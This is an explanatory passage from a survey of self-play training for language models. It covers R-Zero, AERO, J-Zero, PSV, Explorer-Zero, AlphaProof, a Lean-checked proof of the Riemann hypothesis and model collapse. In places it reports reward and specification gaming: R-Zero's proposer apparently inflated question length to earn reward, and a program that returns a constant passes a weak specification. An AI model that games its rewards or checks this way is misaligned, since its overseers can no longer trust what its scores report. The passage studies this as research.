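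The first two remedies deliberately keep self-play shallow, which limits how far the tasks can move beyond the material that people provide. Some evidence suggests that this restraint helps. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plant and repair bugs in short programs, with no limits on how it edited the code. They tested it on bugs that people had written, bugs that language models had made by accident, and a mixture of the two. Performance rose early in training and then fell, with the largest drop on human-written bugs. The proposer had drifted toward bugs that were hard to fix but unlike those that occur in practice, and a failing test doesn't show whether a bug is realistic.

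Choi and colleagues then added 900 reference bugs from the same kinds of sources as the test. The proposer received extra reward for proposing bugs that resembled them, and the solver trained on some of them.

| Training | Bugs repaired, average over four sources |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8% |
| Self-play | 29.1% |
| Self-play, with practice on reference bugs | 29.5% |
| Self-play, with a reward for resembling them | 30.9% |
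| Self-play, with both | 36.1% |

Practice on the reference bugs alone explains little of the 7-point gain, so the gain is not just a result of training on the right kind of problem. Most of the gain came on bugs that language models had made. On purely human bugs, the gain over ordinary self-play was only 1.3 points.

*SWE-growth* (2026) instead adds a teacher model that attempts the same bugs as the solver. In one example, the trained proposer produced a bug that the teacher fixed in all four attempts and the solver in two. Such a gap suggests that the solver has something to learn from the bug, like the gap between the antagonist and the protagonist in PAIRED. A test that fails at random would usually produce no lasting gap, because the teacher would fail it as often as the solver. With the teacher's guidance, the solver reached 32.0% on SWE-bench Pro, 2.8 points more than with self-play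 alone.

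## R-Zero, which marks its own answers by majority vote

Absolute Zero and Self-Play SWE-RL check answers by running code, but most questions can't be checked this way, including most mathematics problems written in English. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in August 2025, uses a vote instead. The solver answers each question ten times, and training treats the most common answer, called the pseudo-label, as correct. R-Zero is a closed loop like AlphaZero's, but it has no fixed rules to decide which answer is right.

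### How the vote sets the rewards

R-Zero begins with two copies of one language model, a proposer (which Huang and colleagues call the challenger) and a solver. Each round has three steps:

1. The proposer writes competition-style mathematics questions and trains on its reward, while the solver stays frozen.
2. The proposer writes 8,000 more questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. R-Zero keeps a question if three to seven of the answers match the most common one.
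3. The solver trains on the kept questions. An answer earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.

If p is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

reward = 1 − 2|p − 1/2| − repetition penalty,

or zero if this comes out negative. Without the penalty, the reward is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when all of them do. The penalty equals the share of the batch that similarly worded questions take up. If a quarter of the questions closely resemble one another, each of them loses 0.25.

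Like DiCode's p(1 − p), this formula favors medium difficulty, but here p measures agreement among the solver's answers instead of success. An ambiguous question earns the full reward if the solver reads it two ways equally often, even though it has no single right answer.

### A vote for the wrong answer

Suppose the proposer's question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3, but adding them counts the 16 multiples of 6 twice, so the answer is 67. The solver often fails to subtract the 16.

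| Answer | Attempts out of ten | Correct? | Solver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 6 | No | 1 |
| 67 | 3 | Yes | 0 |
| 66 | 1 | No | 0 |

The proposer earns 0.8 before any penalty, and R-Zero keeps the question because six matching answers fall within its limits. Training then compares each answer's reward with the average for that question. If new attempts split the same way, the average is 0.6, so an answer of 83 scores 0.4 above it and an answer of 67 scores 0.6 below. This makes the solver more likely to forget to subtract the overlap.

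Suppose that after some training, nine attempts in ten give 83 and one gives the correct answer, 67. The solver's agreement with the vote has risen from 60% to 90%, while its true accuracy has fallen from 30% to 10%. R-Zero now discards the question as too easy and gives the proposer a reward of only 0.2 for similar ones, so further training doesn't correct the mistake.

The vote helps when the right answer is the most common one. If the right answer is 67, a solver that answers 67 four times and gives six different wrong answers still gets the correct pseudo-label. This seems to have happened often at first. On a sample of questions from the first round, the untrained model's answers were right 48% of the time and the pseudo-labels were right 79% of the time, so the solver could learn from its own votes.

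### Three rounds of gains and one of losses

Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero on seven sets of mathematics problems from outside its training loop. The table gives the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, an Alibaba model with four billion weights, and the share of pseudo-labels that matched a stronger model's answers.

| Round | Mathematics score | Correct labels, according to GPT-4o | Correct labels, according to Gemini |
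|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.58 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.06 | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 69.0% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.07 | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.52 | – | 42.2% |

The score rose by 6.49 points in three rounds, mostly in the first. The same model reached 48.99 when it trained on mathematics problems with human-provided answers, so R-Zero did about as well without them. With an untrained proposer, the solver reached only 45.01. Training the proposer therefore accounts for more than half the gain, a much larger share than in Absolute Zero.

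Label accuracy fell steadily according to both GPT-4o and Gemini, but they judged separate samples and their estimates differ by up to 14 points, so the true accuracy is uncertain. Accuracy fell partly because the questions got harder. The solver from the end of round 1 answered 59% of that round's questions correctly, but only 47% of those from round 3.

In longer runs, smaller models stopped improving sooner. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after one round and one with 1.7 billion after two. After four rounds, all three models tested still scored well above where they had started.

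### Measuring how much is new in each round

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran several self-training methods for 15 rounds and looked for an early sign of the decline. They proposed a measure called *learnable information gain*. After each round, they train a small language model on the questions and answers from that round. They then check how well it predicts the text of the next round:

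gain in round t = ℓ(round t) − ℓ(round t − 1).

Here ℓ is the small model's average surprise per token (a word or part of a word) after training on round t − 1. If the new text is no more surprising than the old, the gain is zero.

As a simplified example, suppose three-quarters of the questions in one round are algebra and a quarter are geometry, and the small model learns only these proportions. Its surprise is 0.42 bits for an algebra question and 2 bits for a geometry question, or 0.81 bits on average. If the next round has equal numbers of each, the average rises to 1.21 bits, a gain of 0.40 bits.

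If the rounds come in the opposite order, the small model learns that both kinds are equally likely, so every question costs 1 bit in both rounds. The gain is zero even though the questions have become less varied. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the small model fits the earlier round exactly, then

gain = KL(new ‖ old) + H(new) − H(old),

where the KL divergence measures how far the new round departs from the old one, and the entropy H measures the variety within a round. In the example, the loss of variety exactly cancels the departure.

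This gain compares two rounds of data using the same small model, so it measures how the data have changed, whereas Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress measures how much the learner has improved. Random text would also give a high gain, so a positive gain does not prove that the round contains anything worth learning.

They divide self-training into three phases:

- In Phase I, the gain is positive and accuracy rises.
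- In Phase II, the gain approaches zero and accuracy levels off.
- In Phase III, the gain stays near zero while training continues, and accuracy falls.

They argue that in Phase III the model trains on answers it was already likely to give, which makes those answers even more likely and pushes out correct solutions it finds less often.

### Accuracy over 15 rounds

Wang and colleagues' main example also used Qwen3-4B-Base. The gain reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked in round 4. They first call this run R-Zero, but their appendix describes it as their own basic loop, which checks answers against the true ones. A separate run of R-Zero itself lasted longer. The table gives accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems for four of the six methods they tested.

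| Method | Best accuracy | Round of the best | Accuracy after round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 42.99% | 4 | 28.93% |
| Absolute Zero | 48.27% | 9 | 41.58% |
| R-Zero | 48.74% | 9 | 44.32% |
| R-Diverse, which discourages similar questions | 49.91% | 8 | 45.47% |

R-Zero peaked in round 9 here and in round 3 in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but the round numbers are not directly comparable because the two teams trained for different amounts per round.

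For all six methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping once it had stayed that low for two rounds would have given an average accuracy of 46.32%, compared with 39.01% after round 15. Stopping when accuracy on a separate test stopped improving did slightly better, at 47.01%. The gain is therefore most useful as a stopping signal when no such test is available.

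### Explanations for the decline

Wrong labels are the most obvious explanation, and one of Huang and colleagues' experiments supports it. When a single model played both roles, only 63.4% of its labels were correct in round 1 and 32.6% in round 3, and its score peaked after round 1. But sharing weights between the roles could have hurt its score in other ways.

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main reason learning fails, because it doesn't fail at any particular level of label accuracy. In rounds 2 and 3, roughly half the labels were wrong for both the smallest model and the four-billion-weight model, yet the smallest got worse and the larger one improved. But larger models may tolerate more wrong labels. The basic loop is stronger evidence against the wrong-label explanation, since it used true answers and still lost 14 points.

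There is also evidence that the model's solutions became less diverse. Wang and colleagues had the basic loop's model attempt each of 500 test problems eight times. Between the peak and round 15, the share of problems it solved at least once fell from 75.4% to 55.6%. The average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Some of that drop reflects lower accuracy, but variety among all its solutions, right or wrong, also fell by more than a third. Varied questions also matter, since removing R-Zero's repetition penalty lowered its mathematics score from 49.07 to 45.76.

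Progress would also stop if the gap between checking and solving narrowed too far. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* describes self-training as one model acting as proposer, solver and verifier. Writing and checking a problem is often easier than solving it, so a model can train a solver that is better than itself. But if only the solver improves, the problems and feedback from the other two roles will eventually stop improving it.

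R-Zero's verifier is a majority vote over the solver's own answers, so its advantage over the solver is how much more accurate the vote is than a single attempt. The vote's labels were more accurate than the solver from the start of each round by 31 points on the first round's questions, 16 on the second's and 18 on the third's. These figures are rough because they come from only 200 questions per round, but they fit the explanation.

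The paper on the three roles proposes three conditions for lasting progress. The solver's gains must carry over to the proposer and verifier, the model's size or reasoning time must grow, and the system must look for new information outside the loop. The paper's experiments used coding puzzles like Absolute Zero's and estimated the tasks' epiplexity, which is the amount of reusable structure they contain. Epiplexity fluctuated widely over repeated training instead of rising. The paper did not test a system that meets all three conditions.

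The proposer may also have gamed its reward by writing longer questions. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of R-Zero's questions by counting distinct pairs of neighboring words. The count fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then recovered only because the questions had become much longer. They conclude that the later questions were harder mainly because of their length, not because they required deeper reasoning. Longer questions may also have made the votes less reliable, which could explain part of the fall in label accuracy.

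### Human examples and outside documents

Yu and colleagues' own method, R-Few, adds human examples to R-Zero. Each time the proposer writes a question, it gets zero to five of these examples, chosen at random. The solver trains on both the human examples and the proposer's questions. There are about 2,300 or 11,600 human examples, which is 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions.

In SPICE, as Yu and colleagues describe it, the proposer writes questions based on a large collection of documents. The correct answer comes from the document, so no vote is needed. The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The SPICE scores come from that project's own report, so SPICE's training may have differed in other ways.

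| Training | Model with 4 billion weights | Model with 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of the human questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| All 232,000 human questions, without self-play | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Few also improved for longer than R-Zero before leveling off, and its questions stayed about the same length. With 5% of the questions, R-Few slightly outperformed training on all of them for the larger model but fell 3.6 points short for the smaller one.

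### Solving the problem again

*AERO* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the loop closed but replaces the vote with a stricter check. The model solves the problem twice more, once assuming that the solver's most common answer is wrong and once assuming that the second most common is wrong. The system accepts a label only if the two new solutions agree with each other.

In the earlier example, the model would first assume that 83 is wrong and then that 67 is wrong. If it answered 67 both times, 67 would become the label. If it answered 67 and then 83, AERO would drop the question.

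Gao and colleagues compared this check with majority voting, using answers from the model DeepSeek-R1 as the reference.

| Round | Correct labels by majority vote | Correct labels by solving again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 72.3% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| 4 | 43.3% | 61.0% |
| 5 | 35.1% | 50.9% |

Part of the advantage may come from dropping questions on which the model contradicts itself. The better labels still improved the solver, whose average over nine tests rose from 45.7 to 48.5, compared with 46.9 when AERO used majority voting.

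AERO also trains the proposer on the current round's data but the solver on the previous round's, so that the solver doesn't outgrow the questions. When both the proposer and the solver trained on current data, the mathematics score fell below its starting level by the last rounds. Even with both changes, the gains leveled off by round 5. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to the labels becoming less accurate and partly to the limited capacity of small models.

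### Training the judge too

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a third model, a judge that scores each answer. The solver is rewarded more for high-scoring answers, and the proposer for questions on which the solver scores badly. Scoring doesn't require a single right answer, so J-Zero can also train on open-ended tasks such as creative writing.

The judge trains on pairs of answers, using how the system produced them to determine which should be better. In some pairs, the solver's answer should be better than the proposer's, because only the solver has practiced answering. In the others, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of the task should be better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

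Chu and colleagues tested these assumptions by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. Claude preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's 88% of the time in the first round and about 66% later. It preferred the assembled answer 21% of the time at first, more than half the time from round 4, and 70% to 80% later. Many of the pairs the judge learned from early on therefore had the wrong answer marked as better. The solver-proposer pairs were more reliable early, and the pairs with an assembled answer were more reliable later.

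With the four-billion-weight model, J-Zero kept improving through all ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two.

| Training | Tests with checkable answers | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| R-Zero at its best | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

The version with a frozen judge kept pace with full J-Zero for three rounds and then leveled off. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the solver reaching the limit of what the judge could distinguish, which supports the idea that progress stops when the gap between checking and solving closes.

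J-Zero's judge began as a reward model with eight billion weights, already trained to predict which answers people prefer, rather than as a third copy of the starting model. On the tests with checkable answers, J-Zero beat R-Zero by 3.1 points with the judge frozen, and training the judge added another 1.7. Much of J-Zero's advantage on those tests may therefore come from what the judge had learned before the loop began.

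## Self-set problems checked by formal proof

R-Zero's majority votes became less accurate as its questions got harder, because the votes came from the same model that had trouble answering them. A proof checker avoids this problem because it applies the same rules however hard the theorem is, and it doesn't need to find the proof itself.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program, the *kernel*, checks that every step of a proof follows from axioms, definitions or results it has already accepted. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2a + 2b, which equals 2(a + b) by the distributive law, so it is even. If the proof said that 2a + 2b equals 2ab, the kernel would reject it. A language model can guess the steps, because the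 kernel checks only the finished proof.

Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, define the reliability of a verifier using two sets. For a given problem, let Y be the set of correct answers and Z the set of answers that the verifier accepts. The verifier is

- *sound* if Z ⊆ Y, so that everything it accepts is correct, and
- *complete* if Y ⊆ Z, so that it accepts everything correct.

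A proof checker is sound if its axioms are true and each of its rules derives only true statements from true statements. Every result it accepts must then be true, provided its kernel has no bugs. To guard against bugs, people often check important proofs with several independently written kernels.

Ordinary software tests are not sound. Suppose a program should decide whether a number is prime, and the only test is that it answers "yes" for 3. A program that answers "yes" for 3 and "no" for everything else passes. More tests would catch this program, but a finite set of tests can't cover every input.

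A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no general method of analyzing programs can be both sound and complete. A sound verifier therefore rejects some correct programs, often because it can't find a proof without help. Programmers can get such a program accepted by adding hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes the statement as written, which may not be the statement that someone had in mind. One of the examples in Wilf and colleagues' paper is a program that finds the largest number in a list. Its *specification*, a mathematical description of what the program must do, has two conditions for any list that isn't empty:

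- No number in the list is larger than the output.
- The output is in the list.

Without the second condition, a program could ignore the list and always return 2,147,483,647, the largest number its number format allows. The verifier would correctly accept this program, because no number in the list can be larger.

A correct proof of the intended statement may still not be worth having. A system could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, that 1 + 2 = 3 and so on forever, much as PowerPlay could keep adding entries to a lookup table. The kernel would accept every proof, so a learner that sets its own theorems needs another way to choose which ones to work on.

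### A model that writes specifications and programs

Propose, Solve, Verify (PSV) is a training loop for programs written in Rust. Its verifier, Verus, checks that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, whereas Absolute Zero's interpreter checks a program's output for particular inputs. Verus turns the program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver.

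PSV starts with a set of seed specifications that come from problems people wrote, but it never trains on human-written solutions. Each round has four steps:

1. The solver makes ten attempts at every specification collected so far, and Verus checks them.
2. The system trains a fresh copy of the original model on the accepted programs, using at most one per specification. This copy becomes the next solver.
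3. It labels each specification by the share of attempts that passed: easy (at least 80%), medium (20% to 80%), hard (above zero but below 20%) or impossible (zero).
4. The proposer sees 12 labeled specifications, three of each kind, and writes a new one at a requested difficulty. The system discards duplicates and specifications that are not well formed, and adds the rest to the collection.

The proposer's weights never change, so it has no training reward to exploit. It adapts to the solver only through changes to the examples and labels in its instructions.

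The solver learns only from its successes. Wilf and colleagues did not penalize rejected programs because Verus is incomplete and can reject correct ones, so a penalty could teach the solver to stop writing them.

### Results on outside and practiced problems

Wilf and colleagues used a three-billion-parameter model and three sets of problems. One set contains 274 problems that an earlier project had translated from Dafny, another verification language. The other two are verified versions of MBPP and HumanEval, two standard programming tests. In one experiment, they used the translated problems as seeds and tested the solver on the other two sets. In another, they used the same set for seeding and testing.

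The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt. "Prompting only" is an earlier system, AlphaVerus, which shows a model 50 solved examples without training it. "Seeds only" is a model trained on accepted solutions to the seed problems, without any newly invented problems.

| Test | Seeds | Prompting only | Seeds only | PSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Dafny | 6.5% | 11.0% | 25.3% |
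| HumanEval | Dafny | 7.2% | 11.0% | 16.2% |
| Dafny | Dafny | 24.1% | 34.5% | 65.6% |
| MBPP | MBPP | 6.5% | 3.8% | 36.8% |
| HumanEval | HumanEval | 7.2% | 5.6% | 19.1% |

The first two rows are better evidence of general skill because the solver had not practiced on those problems. The paper's headline improvement of up to 9.6 times comes from the fourth row, where training on the seeds alone did worse than prompting. The improvement over prompting in that row is 5.7 times.

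The results with ten attempts per problem suggest that the new specifications extended the range of problems the solver could solve. PSV solved 80.1% of the Dafny problems at least once in ten attempts, compared with 63.4% for both prompting and training on the seeds alone. Training on the seeds alone made the solver more reliable on a single attempt but did not extend its range.

### More questions and more rounds

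PSV's MBPP score rose with the number of new specifications it generated per round. When the solver practiced on the test problems, increasing the number from 1,000 to 32,000 raised the score from 22.3% to 44.3%. When the seeds came from the Dafny set, increasing it from 4,000 to 32,000 raised the score on MBPP, now an outside test, from 21.8% to 32.0%, but the score on HumanEval, another outside test, stayed at about 14%.

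Wilf and colleagues also spread a fixed number of new specifications over one or more rounds and tested the solver on the Dafny problems.

| New specifications in total | One round | Several rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% | 42.3% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 44.3% |
| 4,000 | 28.0% | 46.9% |

The solver did much better with 1,000 specifications spread over five rounds than with 4,000 in a single round. This may be partly because later specifications suited the solver better. But every round also lets a stronger solver retry all the earlier specifications, which would help even if the new ones weren't adapted to it.

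### What happened without each part

Wilf and colleagues also tested PSV with one part removed at a time. The table gives scores for one attempt, with seeds from the Dafny set.

| Version | Dafny | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PSV | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| No difficulty labels | 60.2% | 23.0% | 13.8% |
| Same examples shown to the proposer every time | 55.0% | 20.3% | 14.3% |
| Training on all programs, verified or not | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |

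Removing verification lowered performance by far the most. Without it, the solver did about as well on MBPP as one trained only on the seeds, and worse on HumanEval, so the thousands of extra specifications did not help on these tests.

Variety mattered more than difficulty, as it did in Absolute Zero. The proposer wrote about two and a half times as many distinct specifications when its set of examples changed. It had weak control over difficulty. The solver passed 55% of its attempts at specifications meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard. Requesting only hard specifications gave slightly worse results than requesting equal numbers of easy and hard ones.

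### Explorer-Zero, which records a state to reach

Many useful tasks, such as booking a trip or tidying a kitchen, are hard to specify mathematically. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of verifier for such tasks. The proposer explores a simulated environment, declares a task and carries it out. The system saves the final state of the environment, and the solver succeeds if it reaches a matching state. The solver receives only the proposer's description of the task, not the saved state or the actions that led to it.

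Every task is achievable, because the proposer has already reached the saved state. But the description may not match that state. If the proposer moves an apple and a mug but mentions only the apple, a solver that follows the description exactly could fail. A filter rejects descriptions that name objects missing from the proposer's actions, but this description would pass.

The proposer also saves the state after each part of the task, and a solver that fails the whole task earns a reward equal to the share of parts it completed. Partial rewards help because the training method compares several attempts at the same task and provides no learning signal if they all earn the same reward. If a solver with a 10% chance of success makes eight attempts, all eight fail 43% of the time, and a pass-or-fail reward then provides no signal. If failed attempts are equally likely to complete zero, one or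 two parts, eight failures have only a 1 in 2,187 chance of all earning the same partial reward.

The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, and it gets bonuses for marking more parts and for using more kinds of action. Liu and colleagues found that the bonus for parts increased the share of the proposer's actions that contributed to the final task, even though such a bonus could encourage padding.

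They tested the method in text-based simulations of a household (ALFWorld) and a science laboratory (ScienceWorld), and in a set of simulated phone and computer apps (AppWorld). The models had 4 billion weights in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and 30 billion in AppWorld. The benchmarks' own tests determined whether an attempt succeeded.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
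| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| R-Zero, with a vote on the final state | 24.3% | 24.8% | 47.3% |
| Self-Challenging, with model-written checks | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

Human-written tasks gave better results than self-made ones. Using both worked best, though the combination also had 200 more training steps. When the proposer wrote tasks without acting them out, and a vote over the solver's final states set the target, the ScienceWorld score was 4.8%, lower than the untrained model's. When the proposer acted out its tasks, but there were no rewards for completing parts of a task, the score was 24.7%.

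### AlphaProof and variants of a target problem

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in Nature in 2025, applies AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean. The unfinished proof replaces the board position, each proof step is a move, and Lean checks whether the proof is complete.

AlphaProof's main training drew on a large collection of mathematics problems that people supplied in ordinary language. A language model translated them into millions of Lean statements, but it translated some inaccurately. These can still be useful practice, because AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement as written. However, proving an inaccurate translation doesn't solve the original problem.

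For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains further after it receives the target problem. A language model writes many variants of that problem, and AlphaProof trains on them, with Lean checking every proof. As a simple example, suppose the target is to prove that n(n + 1)(n + 2) is divisible by 6 for every whole number n.

| Variant | True? | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| n(n + 1) is divisible by 2 | Yes | Half of the target proof |
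| n(n + 1)(n + 2) is divisible by 3 | Yes | The other half |
| n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) is divisible by 24 | Yes | Practice with a harder version |
| n(n + 1)(n + 2) is divisible by 12 | No, it fails for n = 1 | Practice at disproving |

The variants are a self-generated curriculum, but the target problem stays fixed. The system chooses among the endless supply of provable statements by concentrating on those that resemble the target. PSV does something similar when its seeds are the test problems.

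At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems that were not about geometry, including the hardest problem in the competition, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. AlphaProof's computation took days, whereas contestants have nine hours in total.

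The competition's organizers set the problems, and people translated them into Lean by hand. So AlphaProof didn't choose its targets or judge whether the formal statements matched the original problems, but it had to find the answers as well as prove them.

### Schaul's imaginary mathematician

The mathematician agent that Schaul imagined in 2024 would rely less on people. Schaul expects it to learn to break theorems into parts and write its own reusable lemmas, until the growing body of proved results includes the observer's target, the Riemann hypothesis.

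AlphaProof's variants serve a similar purpose to these lemmas, but Schaul's agent doesn't train towards the observer's target. Schaul acknowledges that mathematics is an unusually easy case for such a system, because a proof checker provides most of the reliable feedback that is hard to get elsewhere.

### The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean.

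The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several checkers then accepted the proof. Two of them have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

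Rubinstein (2026) found in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. An independent kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines that passed the same kinds of check.

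People still had to confirm that the formal statements had the right meaning. The release also covers a family of related functions, and two of its statements about them exclude zeros with real part exactly 0. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that some of these functions have such zeros, so changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would make the statements false. An error in the other direction would be harder to notice, because a much weaker statement, such as one that covered only zeros with real part above 0.9, could still have a valid proof.

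The checks also don't explain why the hypothesis is true. Experts told *Transformation*, a Quanta Magazine column, that the outline in Alpöge's announcement made no sense to them, and one took it seriously only because of the Lean proof. Rubinstein has begun a guide for human readers. Its second version was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 unproved hypotheses.

### Human guidance and literature in the proof

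Schaul's test of success has been met by a different kind of system from the one he imagined. According to Quanta Magazine, the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis seems to have required Alpöge's expertise, unlike other recent results from AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

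Alpöge steered the work towards combining two ideas that he had seen work in a simpler setting. Claude then supplied much of the technical argument and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". Its suggestions included chaining together a very large number of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another.

The proof also draws heavily on earlier mathematics. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, traces the proof's central estimate to several established areas of number theory. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

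| | Schaul's imagined system | The 2026 proof |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | A list of theorems and conjectures | Mathlib, published number theory and Claude's earlier training |
| Choice of direction | The agent | Alpöge and Claude |
| Human input along the way | None | Months of expert guidance |
| Verifier | A proof checker such as Lean | Lean |

No public information shows to what extent Claude set its own problems, either in training or while working on the proof, so the proof is not evidence for or against the idea that a closed system could have found it.

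## Where each system's information comes from

When Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, it could draw on Alpöge's guidance and decades of published number theory, while AlphaZero had only the rules of a game. A model that learns by imitating its own output receives no outside input, so starting with it is the simplest way to see what such input contributes.

### A model that imitates itself

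Suppose a language model writes a large amount of text, and a successor trains to predict that text. If Q is the distribution of the old model's output and R is the successor's, the successor's average loss is

loss = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ R).

The successor can't change the entropy H(Q), and the KL divergence is zero only when R and Q are identical. The successor with the lowest loss is therefore an exact copy, as Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. This loss counts every difference from the old model as an error, even if it makes the successor better.

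In practice, the successor is trained on only a finite sample, so it can't copy the old model exactly. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ. If the successor reproduces the frequencies in a sample of N outputs, diversity falls by a fraction 1/N on average. With N = 100, 99% of the diversity remains after one round and about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100 rounds. With N = 10,000, 99% remains after 100 rounds.

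Rare outputs tend to disappear first. An output with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100, and a successor trained without it will never produce it. If the process continues with samples of the same size, eventually only one output remains. The chance that a given output is the one that remains equals its original probability, so the 1% output is lost 99 times in 100, even if it was the only correct answer.

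### Keeping the original data

This degeneration over successive generations is known as *model collapse*. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained the model further on Wikipedia articles. The model then read each block of 64 tokens in the training data and predicted the next 64. These predictions formed an artificial dataset of the same size, which was used to train the next generation.

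Later generations of the model were worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. They produced more of the passages to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some that the original would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly. They also trained these models for ten passes through the data instead of five, so keeping the original data may not explain the whole difference.

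Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two methods. One replaces the data in each round, and the other adds new synthetic data to everything collected so far. For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, they could calculate the average error exactly. The table shows this error as a multiple of the first model's error.

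| Models trained in sequence | Training on the latest data only | Training on all data so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.64 |

If each model's output replaces the previous training data, every round adds the same amount of new error. If the data accumulate instead, round i supplies only 1/i of the training set, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to a wider class of models.

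Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained small language models on children's stories. The loss on real stories rose each round when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they kept all the earlier data. Larger sets of purely synthetic stories slowed this rise without stopping it, so the benefit of keeping earlier data did not come only from having more data. Models that generate images of faces still got slowly worse with accumulated data and stopped producing details such as glasses.

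GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment. The small models were protected by data from outside their own loop, which did not have to be written by people.

Accumulating data prevents collapse in the regression example, but it doesn't improve the model. After 100 rounds, the error is still 63% higher than the first model's. The model gets no new information about the true relationship from imitating its own output, and the original data can only limit how much the error grows.

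### Mixing in outside data

Zenil and colleagues also describe a model that receives some outside data in every round. Let P be the outside distribution that the model should match and Qₜ the model's distribution after t rounds. If a share αₜ of the next update comes from outside, then

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ.

Each round multiplies the remaining gap between Q and P by 1 − αₜ, so the long-run gap depends on the product of these factors over the whole schedule of shares. The table compares three schedules.

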